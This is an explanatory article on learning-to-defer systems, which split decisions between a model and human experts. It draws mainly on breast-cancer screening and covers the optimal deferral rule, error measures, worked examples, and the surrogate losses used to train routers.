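# Learning to defer: AI systems that send only some cases to human experts

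## What a deferral system does and what it means for a person to check it

Learning to defer is a machine learning method for dividing decisions between a model and a human expert. A deferral system assigns each case to one or the other. The model handles most cases alone, and a clinician or other specialist gets the rest, ideally the cases that the specialist would judge better than the model. Much of the evidence comes from medical imaging, especially breast screening.

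In routine breast screening, a model can score how likely a woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is to show cancer. If the score is very low, the system reports the examination as normal and no radiologist opens the images. Otherwise, a radiologist reads the images and decides whether she needs further tests. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained a CE mark, the approval that a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for AI that works this way in organised screening programmes. It was the first such clearance for breast screening, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*.

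A deferral system has two parts. The predictor is the model that makes the decision when no person does. The router, which technical papers call the rejector, decides who handles each case. Deferred cases are those the router sends to a person, and kept cases are those the AI decides without a person looking at them. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) combines the two parts into a single function that returns either the prediction, h(x), or the symbol ∅, meaning no answer. In a deferral system, a person's decision replaces ∅.

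Coverage is the share of all cases that the AI keeps. At a coverage of 90%, about one case in ten goes to a person. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for setting coverage, in which the user chooses a target and then finds the threshold that meets it on cases held back from training.

The router can be as simple as two thresholds on the predictor's score. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used that design in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a study that Vara funded. Examinations that scored below the lower threshold counted as confidently normal, those above the upper threshold counted as confidently suspicious, and a radiologist decided the rest. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, a router from Google DeepMind and Google Research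 that also accepts the AI's reading at very low and very high scores and defers the cases in between. CoDoC does not need access to the image. Both groups used past cases, so neither router affected any patient's result.

The AI in Vara's certified product can close a case only as normal, and every other examination goes to at least one radiologist. The only possible error in a case the AI closes is therefore a missed cancer. False alarms can occur only in the deferred cases, which a person decides.

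### Advice, full automation and deferral

Most AI in radiology gives advice. Constantin traces this software from the detection tools of the early 2000s, which marked a region for the doctor to inspect, to deep-learning tools that also rate how suspicious a finding looks. The radiologist still reads every image and can ignore the software, so coverage is zero. In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023) studied an arrangement of this kind, in which two radiologists read each examination with the AI's output as support.

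Full automation is the other extreme. The AI decides every case, so coverage is 100% and there is no router. Leibig and colleagues also simulated this for comparison, using a single threshold and referring no cases.

A deferral system decides some cases itself and sends the rest to a person, sometimes with advice. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish trial, run from 2022 to 2024, in which the AI tool Transpara sorted the mammograms. Those it classed as low-risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Leibig and colleagues instead modelled radiologists who read the deferred cases without knowing how the AI had classified them. Both designs treat the cases the AI keeps in the same way, but they differ in how much the clinician learns about the model from the deferred cases.

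The word "triage" can be confusing because people use it both for deferral and for systems in which the AI decides no cases alone. A Swedish trial randomised more than 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the software in the AI arm sent low-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two. This routing saves a good deal of work, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, so by the definitions above, coverage was zero and the AI was an adviser. Good results from this design are not direct evidence of what happens when no radiologist reads a mammogram.

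### From the reject option to learning to defer

In 1957, C. K. Chow gave machines that read printed characters a reject option, which let them decline to name a character when no match was clear enough. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) credits a 1970 paper by Chow with formalising the trade-off. A stricter machine makes fewer errors but rejects more characters, and the right balance depends on the consequences of a rejection. Researchers in character recognition continued to use the idea for decades. For example, Garris and Wilson (1992) compared two ways of rejecting characters in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*.

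Later work, called selective classification, studied how the error rate on the kept cases changes with coverage. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener described that relation systematically in 2010, and Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the work to deep neural networks in 2017. Doku notes that in most of this literature, abstaining means only not answering, and what happens to the case afterwards is not part of the problem.

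The reasons for abstaining likewise concerned only the model, not whether the person receiving the case would do better. Hendrickx and colleagues divide them into two types. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right answer from the features it has, perhaps because the same features occur with both answers. For example, a faint shadow on a mammogram may be a tumour in one woman and normal tissue in another. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike the training data, as when a clinic installs a make of scanner whose images the model has never processed.

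Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) brought that person into the problem in *Predict Responsibly*, the paper that proposed learning to defer. They imagine a model that detects melanoma and can pass a case to a doctor. The model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so a rule based on its own confidence would pass those on. But suppose the doctor is even worse at them. Then the model should decide despite its doubt. And where the doctor is especially good, the model should pass cases on more readily than its doubt alone would suggest. The router has to weigh the model's likely error against the expert's, case by case, and the older reject option turns out to be the special case in which the expert is equally reliable on everything. (The exact rule comes in the next section.)

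Madras and colleagues also assumed that the human might have information the model lacks, such as the result of an extra test, and might be biased against some groups. Their supporting evidence comes only from simulations. They built artificial decision-makers with chosen flaws because records of real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that researchers studying automation in medicine had been comparing the average accuracy of doctors and algorithms as though the only choice were to automate all cases or none. They use the example of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5% and the algorithm 4%, but dividing the cases between them lowered the rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the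 images and did much worse than its average on a small number of others. Giving the easy images to the algorithm also freed doctors' time, so several could look at each hard one. Part of the gain therefore comes from extra human effort on the deferred cases, and a hospital that doesn't spend the saved time on them should not expect the full gain.

### How screening programmes count errors

To illustrate the measures specific to breast screening, suppose 1,000 women attend and 10 of them have breast cancer. The radiologists call back 50 women for further tests, and 8 of them turn out to have cancer.

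- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening picks out: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears: 948 of 990, or about 96%.
- The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the programme calls back: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

These figures are invented but close to real ones. Under standard reading in the Spanish trial, the recall rate was 4.8% and radiologists found 6.3 cancers per 1,000 women, AuntMinnie reports. A programme can nearly always raise sensitivity by recalling more women, but this causes anxiety and unnecessary procedures for healthy women.

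That leaves two women in the example who have cancer and a clear result. If a doctor diagnoses the disease before the next scheduled screen, it is an interval cancer. Some tumours develop after the mammogram, so not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* says that roughly 20 to 30% of interval cancers might have been visible on the earlier images.

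European programmes guard against missed cancers with double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that in Norway and most other organised programmes in Europe, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually decides the outcome if the two disagree or both find something suspicious. Double reading is expensive, given that Vara estimates about 97% of the images are normal, and the expense is the main practical argument for letting an AI handle some of them itself.

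Sensitivity is hard to compare across studies because they divide by different totals. Leibig and colleagues counted only the cancers that screening had found, so the two readers together score 100% by definition. A single radiologist scored 87.2% at the sites that had supplied no training data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service, followed women for 39 months, so it could also count cancers that were found after a clear screening result. The first reader's sensitivity in that study was 43.7%. Much of the gap probably comes from the different denominators, so the two figures are a poor basis for comparing German and British radiologists.

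The choice of denominator matters even more once a deferral system is in use. If the AI wrongly labels a case normal and does not send it to a person, screening misses that cancer, and a count of screen-detected cancers leaves it out. The system could therefore miss many tumours without any fall in sensitivity measured against that count. Only later diagnoses, or a deliberate second look at the cases the AI kept, would reveal them.

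### Two kinds of check

A human "check" on an AI can mean two things. In a case-level check, a person examines a particular decision and can change it before it takes effect, as the second radiologist does in double reading, or as a radiologist does when overruling the software's advice. In a system-level check, people can discover that the AI as a whole is making errors, and can correct or stop it.

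The National Health Service study includes an example of a system-level check. After testing Google's AI on past mammograms, the researchers ran it at 12 screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The live data differed from the data used for the original settings, and the thresholds needed recalibration. A radiologist looking at a single mammogram could not have discovered this, because it required comparing many cases.

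People can check an AI system's individual reports without checking its overall performance, or do the second without the first. A radiologist who approves AI reports one at a time may correct several a week without noticing that the faulty ones all come from the same scanner. A screening programme that compares its interval cancers with the AI's past reports may spot that pattern, but too late to correct the reports of the women whose cancers revealed it.

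Deferral deliberately removes the human check on each case the system keeps. Raghu and colleagues define automated cases as those that receive no human effort, which is how deferral saves work. If a radiologist glanced at every kept mammogram, the system would go back to advising the radiologist. Leibig and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that average the radiologist's opinion with the model's, because the radiologist still has to read every case. Raghu and colleagues include an optional weight in their framework that makes an algorithm's error count for more than a doctor's, and one reason they give for using it is that automated errors may be harder to identify and correct.

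So any check on the cases the system keeps has to be a check on the system as a whole. Vara seems to agree, at least in how it presents its product. Constantin reports that the company credits its certification more to the safety layer around the model than to the model itself.

The radiologist's position is less clear. On a deferred case she has full authority, but she may have no machine decision to review. In the design of Leibig and colleagues, she reads the images afresh, as she did before the AI was introduced. She could do this well for years without seeing any case the AI had closed. She or the programme might still learn something from her work about how the AI performs on those cases. The following sections examine evidence on whether they learn enough for her work to count as a check on the AI.

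## The rule for when a case should go to a person

A router should keep the errors of the whole system low, whoever makes them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, expressed this aim as a system loss. In its simplest form, it is the share of cases that the system gets wrong. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) write it this way in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*:

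L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) · 1(m ≠ y) ]

Here x is the information the system has about a case, such as the mammogram, and y is the true answer. The predictor's answer is h(x) and the clinician's is m. The router's choice, r(x), is 0 if the system keeps the case and 1 if it defers. The expression 1(…) is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false, so 1(m ≠ y) is 1 when the clinician is wrong. Because r(x) is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms is zero for each case, and only the mistakes of whoever decided the case count. E is the average over all cases.

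To find the best rule, take one case at a time. If the system keeps the case, the predictor does best to give the most probable answer. Its chance of error is then 1 − max_k P(y=k|x), where k runs through the possible answers. If the system defers, the chance of error is 1 − P(m=y|x), where P(m=y|x) is the probability that the clinician gets such a case right. The router should pick the smaller of the two, which means deferring when

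P(m=y|x) ≥ max_k P(y=k|x).

The choice in one case doesn't restrict the choice in another, so the rule that is best for each case also gives the lowest average loss. If a predictor doesn't always find the most probable answer, the router compares the clinician's chance of being right with that predictor's chance, P(h(x)=y|x). Developers don't know these probabilities exactly, so they have to estimate them or train the router with a surrogate loss, which the next section explains.

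P(m=y|x) depends only on x, although the clinician may know more, for instance from speaking to the patient. The router has to choose before it has that information, so the probability averages over whatever the clinician might find out. It also averages over clinicians if cases go to whoever is on duty. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves for squared error that replacing the experts' differing answers with one average answer gives the wrong system loss. Suppose that three in five radiologists would recall a certain woman who has cancer. The majority is right, but if the system defers her case to one radiologist at random, she has a 40% chance of a wrong "all clear".

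### A worked example

Suppose that a clinic has 1,000 cases of three types, and the router can tell the types apart. The figures are invented.

| Type | Cases | AI errors | Clinician errors | Errors of an improved AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 7 (99% right) | 21 (97% right) | 7 (99% right) |
| B | 200 | 20 (90% right) | 16 (92% right) | 10 (95% right) |
| C | 100 | 30 (70% right) | 15 (85% right) | 10 (90% right) |
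| All | 1,000 | 57 | 52 | 27 |

Under the rule, the original AI keeps type A cases and defers types B and C to the clinician. The system makes 7 + 16 + 15 = 38 errors, fewer than the AI alone (57) or the clinician alone (52), so it achieves complementarity. This can't be predicted from the overall accuracies of the AI (94.3%) and the clinician (94.8%).

Then the AI improves to 95% on B and 90% on C. The clinician's accuracy hasn't changed, but the AI now beats her on every type, so the rule defers nothing and the system makes 27 errors. If the clinic kept sending her B and C, it would make 38 errors, 11 more than the AI makes alone. She would have avoided some of the AI's remaining errors, but the router cannot separate those cases from the rest.

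Whether a clinician can still reduce errors depends partly on how finely the router can sort the cases. Suppose half of the type C cases involve dense breast tissue, and that on those the improved AI is right 84% of the time and the clinician 94%. On the other half, the AI is right 96% of the time and the clinician 76%, so the averages for type C are still 90% and 85%. A router that can recognise dense tissue would defer those 50 cases and prevent five errors, bringing the total to 22.

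The clinician's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. They add time to the rule, so the router uses the clinician's chance of being right at that moment. If the example clinician's accuracy on type B cases fell from 92% to 89% before lunch, the original AI, which is 90% accurate on them, should take over those cases until her accuracy recovered.

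### When readings are costly or scarce

The rule so far ignores the clinician's time. Mozannar and Sontag account for it by adding a penalty c(x) to the loss whenever the system defers. The router then defers only if P(m=y|x) − c(x) is at least as large as the AI's chance of being right. The penalty is measured in errors. If the clinic is willing to use up to 20 readings to prevent one error, c is 1/20, or 0.05. With the original AI, a reading of a type C case prevents 0.15 errors on average, and a reading of a type B case only 0.02. With c at 0.05, the clinic should therefore defer type C cases and leave type B cases to the AI.

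A clinic may instead have a fixed number of radiologist readings available. Okati and colleagues prove that the best rule then has the same form. The router subtracts the radiologist's expected loss on each case from the AI's and defers when the difference exceeds a threshold t, set just high enough to stay within the limit. With 100 readings available, the clinic should use them all on type C, and the system makes 7 + 20 + 15 = 42 errors. Another 50 readings would go to type B and prevent one more error. The first 100 readings prevent 15 errors and the next 200 prevent four, so a clinic with little radiologist time can still get most of the benefit.

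These sums treat a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which no screening programme does. The general version of the loss in Mozannar and Sontag allows each error its own penalty. The router then compares expected penalties, which may change its decision about a case.

### Why low confidence is not enough

A confidence threshold uses only the right-hand side of the rule, the AI's chance of being right. That is enough if the clinician is equally reliable on every case. Every deferral then has the same expected loss, c, and Mozannar and Sontag note that the model should decide only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. A threshold can also work when the clinician's reliability varies. In the example, the AI is least accurate on type C, where the clinician also has the largest advantage, so deferring the cases where the AI is least confident first gives the same 42 errors with 100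 readings.

Suppose the example stays the same except that the type C images are too blurred for anyone to read well, and the clinician is right on only 60% of them. With 100 readings, a confidence threshold still sends her the type C images, and the system makes 67 errors, ten more than the original AI makes alone. The optimal rule leaves type C to the AI and uses the readings on half of type B. The system then makes 55 errors, two fewer than the original AI alone.

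A threshold can also go out of date. With the original AI, the clinic does best by deferring every case below 92% confidence. After the AI improves, the same threshold still defers type C cases, which causes five unnecessary errors.

Doku proves that raising the threshold never makes the model less accurate on the cases it keeps if there is no band of confidence in which the model does better than it does on all the cases above that band combined. A developer can test this condition on past data and probably should. But the condition doesn't involve the clinician, so a model can satisfy it and still send her the cases she is worst at.

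In practice, the AI's confidence may often be a good guide. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy in their setting automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. This agrees with the optimal rule if people's advantage over the AI is largest where the AI is least sure. That seems plausible for many tasks, but checking it requires measuring people's performance as well as the AI's.

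### Combining two opinions

Even the optimal rule can only choose between two decision-makers, and some cases need what both of them know. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible answers. The model has one fact, perhaps from the patient's vital signs, that rules out two of the answers. The clinician has another, from the patient's history, that also rules out two. Each can only guess between the two that remain, so the system is right half the time whichever one the router picks. Together, the two facts identify the answer with certainty. The paper therefore proposes asking the clinician for her information and feeding it to a second model, which then makes the decision.

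It might seem simpler to ask the AI and the clinician for a probability each and combine the two numbers. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no fixed formula can do this safely. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Two or more agents, human or machine, each give a probability for a yes-or-no question.
- Every agent is calibrated: of the cases it rates 80%, 80% turn out to be "yes".
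- The formula receives the stated probabilities and nothing else, and the same probabilities always produce the same answer.
- Only the number of correct answers matters.

Peng and colleagues call a formula reliable if it is never less accurate than the worst of the agents, whatever the population of cases. They prove that a formula can meet this weak requirement only if it always follows the same agent, except possibly in exact 50–50 ties or when some agent is completely certain.

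A small example, built like the counterexamples in the proof, shows what goes wrong. It has 100 patients in two groups of 50. In the first group, the AI gives 40 patients a 90% chance of disease, and 36 of them have it. The clinician is certain that those 36 are sick. She gives a 20% chance to the other four, who are healthy, and to one sick patient outside the 40. The AI is certain that this patient is sick. Both are certain, and right, about the remaining nine. So the AI alone makes four errors and the clinician alone makes one. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each makes five errors in total because their roles are reversed in the second group.

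Following whichever of the two is more confident produces eight errors. In the first group, this rule chooses the AI's 90% over the clinician's 20%, because 90% is further from an even chance, and all four healthy patients get the wrong answer. In the second group, the roles are reversed and there are four more errors. Averaging the probabilities does no better, because the average of 90% and 20% is 55%, which is still a "yes". The AI's 90% is accurate over all the patients who receive it, but of those patients, none whom the clinician rates at 20% are sick. Calibration describes each agent separately, while the formula depends on how their errors overlap.

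Records of how both agents did on the same past cases would provide this information. In the example, they would show that the clinician makes no errors on the 40 patients the AI rates at 90% and four on the five patients it rates at 20%. A router trained on these records would defer the 40 patients and leave the rest to the AI, and the system would make one error in 100. A confidence threshold would instead defer the five patients first, because the AI is less sure of them, and keep the 40, so the system would make eight errors again.

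The theorem does not apply to learning to defer, because the router learns from cases for which the developer has the model's answer, the expert's answer and the truth. Peng and colleagues take their result to suggest that a guarantee requires such data. The theorem implies that every formula of this kind fails on some population, but not that combining opinions usually fails. Peng and colleagues leave open, among other questions, whether the result extends to more than two possible answers and which restrictions on the population would make collaboration safe. Results are better for some other measures of error. For example, averaging the probabilities is already reliable if the aim is a low squared error.

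In practice, the exception for certainty lets one agent decide every case except those where the other is certain and overrules it. Peng and colleagues give the example of "robot referees", which make line calls in tennis and offside calls in football when the algorithm is certain. A screening AI that closes only the lowest-scoring mammograms does not fit the exception, because a very low score is not certainty. According to the theorem, even an agent's calibrated 95% confidence can be a bad reason to follow it once the other agent's opinion is known.

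### What the clinician knows that the model does not

Before building a router, a hospital might want to find out whether its clinicians can add anything to the algorithm's predictions. Comparing their accuracy with the algorithm's will not show this. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for information about the outcome that the expert uses but the algorithm's inputs do not contain, which later work calls residual expertise. If the expert has none, her decisions should be unrelated to outcomes among patients with identical inputs.

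They tested this on 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. The standard risk score uses nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and pulse. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the physicians.

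The score was arguably a better guide to admission than the physicians' judgment, but the physicians must have used information outside it. The researchers matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics and looked at what would happen if the two patients in each pair swapped decisions. The swap would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. So when only one patient in a pair needed admission and the physicians admitted only one, they nearly always chose correctly. The researchers mention one possible factor, blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't part of the score.

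*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) extended the idea to cases that differ but that a set of algorithms cannot usefully tell apart. It compared three radiologists with eight leading models on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority view of five other radiologists as the truth. The radiologists and the models did about equally well overall in diagnosing a collapsed lung (atelectasis). However, all eight models reported a collapse on 148 of the X-rays. The radiologists had only the same images, yet they correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group who did not have the condition. Each radiologist also beat every model on this group by a standard measure of how closely readings track the truth.

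### When that knowledge changes the decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) object in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that such tests measure the wrong thing. A clinician's knowledge has value for a decision only if it would change what the hospital does. If a patient will have a biopsy whatever the radiologist thinks, the radiologist's opinion makes no difference, even if it is well informed.

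The 148 X-rays show how this can happen. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The models called all of them positive and so made 42 errors. The first radiologist would have made 41 errors and the second 51, because they also missed some real cases. When the second radiologist says "no collapse", the probability of a collapse falls from 72% to 59%. A collapse is still more likely than not, so answering "yes" still gives fewer errors.

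Shah and colleagues measure the value of a reading by what they call boundary regret:

BR(x, h) = max_a R(a | x, h) − R(a₀ | x, h)

In this formula, h is the human's reading, not the predictor. R(a | x, h) is the expected reward of action a given that reading, and a₀ is the action the model would choose alone. Boundary regret is the expected reward the hospital would lose by ignoring the reading. It is zero if a₀ is still the best action and positive if the reading moves the probability across the boundary where another action becomes better.

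They prove that the average boundary regret over all possible readings equals the value of consulting the human. Averaged over those readings, the probabilities are the same as before anyone looked, so the expected reward of sticking with a₀ does not change. Any gain must come from readings that change the action. The first radiologist's "no" lowers the probability of a collapse to 49%, just across the boundary. She says "no" 35 times and is right 18 times and wrong 17, so consulting her reduces the errors in 148 readings by one, from 42 to 41.

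The measure assumes that the hospital makes the best use of each reading, so it gives an upper limit on the reading's value. It also counts only the reading's effect on that one case, and leaves out anything the reading might reveal about the AI's other decisions.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They combined one model with five radiologists and five conditions, which gave 25 reader-task pairs on 500 images, and took the majority view of the other radiologists as the truth. For each pair, they calculated how closely the improvement in prediction from each reading tracked its boundary regret. They did this under three reward settings, in which a missed disease counted the same as a false alarm, five times as much, or one-fifth as much. The setting determines how probable a disease must be before the hospital should act. They later repeated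 the analysis with six models and eight radiologists.

| Worse error | Act if probability exceeds | Average correlation, 25 pairs | Average correlation, 240 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | +0.477 | +0.470 |
| Missed disease | 1/6 | −0.051 | +0.196 |
| False alarm | 5/6 | −0.112 | −0.056 |

When the two kinds of error were weighted equally, the readings that gave the model the most new information also tended to be the ones that mattered, and this held in all 25 pairs. When the errors were weighted unequally, the link largely disappeared, although the radiologists, the model and the images were the same. When false alarms were the worse error, 18 of the 25 pairs had no boundary regret at all, so the figure of −0.112 comes from only seven. Shah and colleagues say the correlation inverts, which seems too strong because the negative values are close to zero and one of them turned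 positive in the larger set. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that a test of residual expertise can be a poor guide to which readings are worth having.

### Choosing cases for scarce review

The same paper compares ways of choosing which cases the radiologist should read. With equal costs and enough time to review 10% of the images, ranking them by expected boundary regret raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Deferring the cases closest to the decision boundary, which here is the same as using a confidence threshold, raised it by 7.4 points. Ranking by residual expertise raised it by 4.6 points, little better than the 3.9 from picking at random. In the larger set of 240 pairs, boundary regret raised accuracy by 7.9 points, only slightly more than the confidence threshold's 7.6.

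A learning-to-defer router had the smallest gain, at 2.9 points, but this reflects the version Shah and colleagues tested more than the method. When they replaced its simple logistic classifier with a small decision tree, the gain rose to 8.0 points. They acknowledge that a flexible enough router with the same goal could produce the same ranking as boundary regret. Each router had only 280 cases to learn from.

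The gains were also large partly because the model was weak. Reviewing half of the images raised accuracy by 33 points, so the model alone must have been wrong on at least a third of all the images. A hospital with a better AI should expect smaller gains. In a separate test on everyday photographs with highly accurate classifiers, even the readings that disagreed most with the model changed the best action only about 3 to 6% of the time.

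When a missed disease was the worse error, boundary regret and distance from the boundary performed about equally in the original 25 pairs, but in the larger set boundary regret did better at every review budget except the largest, where the two were close. When a false alarm was the worse error, no method gained much, because hardly any reading could change the action.

Boundary regret is also sensitive to errors in the probabilities. When Shah and colleagues moderately shifted the model's estimates in one simulation, the human's reading appeared to have value in about half of the cases where it had none. A hospital that wants to rank cases this way first needs well-calibrated estimates of how likely the disease is and of what its radiologists are likely to report.

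The rule must also specify how many false alarms a missed disease is worth. Shah and colleagues ranked the images as if the two errors were equally bad, then scored the results as if a missed disease were five times worse. When the radiologist had time to review up to 20% of the images, this ranking selected none of the same images as a ranking that used the five-to-one weighting.

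## How the router is trained and what data it needs

The optimal rule compares the predictor's chance of being right with the clinician's. Developers have to estimate both chances from past cases, usually by training a neural network. They cannot train the network directly on the system loss, the share of cases that end in a wrong decision, even though it is the natural target.

### Why the error count needs a substitute

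At each training step, the software calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's parameters would affect the loss, then shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. An error count can't provide this direction because a tiny change usually alters no decisions, which leaves the count the same, and when a decision does flip, the count jumps.

A deferral system also has two parts to fit at once, the predictor and the router. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied a simple version in which each part divides the cases with a straight line, or a flat surface if there are many features. If one line could classify every case correctly without deferral, a standard method would find it quickly. They prove that with deferral, even when some pair of lines makes no errors, no efficient algorithm always finds a pair that does even slightly better than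 a coin toss, unless NP = RP. Most complexity theorists think that equality is false. The proof concerns the worst possible data, and real data may be much easier. They also give an exact method for finding the best pair of lines, but it is too slow for large datasets.

Most developers therefore train with a surrogate loss, a smooth objective that should be lowest where the error count is lowest.

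### A loss with an extra "defer" class

Most later work starts from the surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020. It treats deferral as one more possible answer. A network that reads mammograms would normally have two outputs, "cancer" and "normal", and now has a third, "defer". The network gives each output a score, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The largest share decides what happens, so the case goes to the radiologist if "defer" comes out on top. The loss for one training case is

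loss = −log q_y − 1(m = y) · log q_defer

where q_y is the share of the true answer and q_defer is the share of "defer".

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is close to zero when the true answer has nearly all the share, and it grows without limit as the true answer's share approaches zero. The second term does the same for "defer", but only if the clinician was right about this case (m = y). If she was wrong, the second term is zero, and training lowers the loss by moving share from "defer" and the wrong answer to the true one.

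Suppose a woman has cancer and the network assigns shares of 0.5 to "cancer", 0.2 to "normal" and 0.3 to "defer". If the radiologist missed the cancer, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the radiologist found it, the loss also includes −log 0.3, or 1.20, for a total of 1.89, and training can reduce it by raising the share for either "cancer" or "defer".

Over many cases, these adjustments add up to the optimal rule. Suppose the network cannot tell apart 100 mammograms, 70 with cancer and 30 without, and the radiologist was right about 85 of them. The loss then has 70 terms that favour "cancer", 30 that favour "normal" and 85 that favour "defer". The total loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to these counts, at 70/185, 30/185 and 85/185, or about 38%, 16% and 46%. "Defer" has the largest share because 85 is more than 70, which is the same comparison as in the optimal rule. In general,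 the best share is P(y=k|x) / (1 + P(m=y|x)) for answer k and P(m=y|x) / (1 + P(m=y|x)) for "defer". The denominator is the same for every share, so it doesn't affect which is largest.

### What consistency guarantees

Mozannar and Sontag prove that their loss is consistent, which means that minimising it also minimises the system's error rate. They assume that training can choose among all possible functions and that it minimises the true average loss, which would take unlimited data. Real networks have a fixed design and are trained on a limited number of cases, so the guarantee is much weaker for them.

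Mozannar, Lang and colleagues showed this with artificial data for which a perfect pair of lines existed. Neither the 2020 surrogate nor any other earlier method they tried got close to zero error. The reason is that both terms of the loss apply when the clinician is right. Because the shares add up to 1, the loss then cannot fall below 1.39, its value when the true answer and "defer" have half each. Training keeps pushing the predictor to fit cases that the clinician could have handled. A very flexible network can fit these along with the rest, but a simple one may fit them at the expense of cases where the clinician would be wrong.

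Their replacement puts the two shares inside one logarithm:

loss = −2 log( q_y + 1(m = y) · q_defer )

If the clinician is right, the loss reaches zero whether the share goes to the true answer or to "defer", so the predictor does not need to get the case right. This loss is provably realizable-consistent, which means that if some predictor and router of the chosen type make no errors, minimising the loss finds such a pair. The definition again refers to the true average loss, and real tasks seldom allow zero error.

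The new loss got close to zero error on the artificial data. In a noisier version, where the best possible error was about 7.5%, its error was 17.8%, compared with 21.4% for the 2020 surrogate and 11.2% for the exact method. Its results on real datasets were more modest, and the researchers call it competitive with the best earlier method.

They could not establish whether their loss was also consistent in the original sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) settled the question in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* by proving that a surrogate can have both properties.

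A predictor that is allowed to ignore some cases during training can become very poor at them. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues warn that its errors may be high across a large part of the data, and they offer an optional loss term that trains it on every case. Adding the term gives up the realizable guarantee, but it may still be worthwhile in a hospital, where the predictor would otherwise be a bad substitute when no radiologist is available.

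### Estimating the clinician's chance of being right

A network trained with the 2020 surrogate can route cases well and still give a useless estimate of how reliable the clinician is. The developer calculates this estimate by dividing q_defer by 1 − q_defer. In the example with 100 mammograms, this gives 0.46/0.54, or 85%, which is the correct value. But if q_defer rises above one half, the estimate exceeds 100%. This can happen because training rarely reaches the exact minimum of the loss, where q_defer never exceeds one half.

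Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, tested a network trained to defer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and guessed on the rest. For 39.4% of the test images, the network estimated the expert's chance of being right at above 100%.

Their fix replaces the shares with separate yes-or-no questions. One output estimates the probability of "cancer", another that of "normal" and a third the probability that the clinician is right, and none has to shrink when another grows. This one-vs-all loss is also consistent. Its estimates of the expert's reliability were off by 3.01 percentage points on average, compared with 7.58 for the 2020 surrogate, even after the researchers capped the surrogate's impossible values at 100%. The system's accuracy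 was about the same or better.

The drawback is that the probabilities of the possible answers no longer add up to 1, so only the highest is usable. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that the method may do worse when data are scarce or one class is very rare, as is usual in cancer screening. A clinic that only needs to choose between the model and the expert can tolerate poor estimates if they correctly show which is more likely to be right, but a clinic that ranks cases for limited expert review needs accurate estimates.

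### Training a router around a locked predictor

The losses described so far train the predictor and the router together, in one stage. Hospitals often can't do this, because the predictor is a commercial product that they aren't allowed to alter. Two-stage training keeps the existing predictor and trains only the router.

Adding the router after the predictor is trained can make the system less accurate, which Mozannar and Sontag illustrate with two groups of patients. The clinician is perfect on the larger group, and the predictor can only draw a straight line. If the predictor is trained alone, its line has to cover both groups and fits neither well. The router can then only choose between the clinician and that poorly fitting line. With joint training, the predictor could fit the smaller group while the router sent the larger one to the clinician. The loss of accuracy should be smaller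 with a large, accurate predictor, which has less need to specialise.

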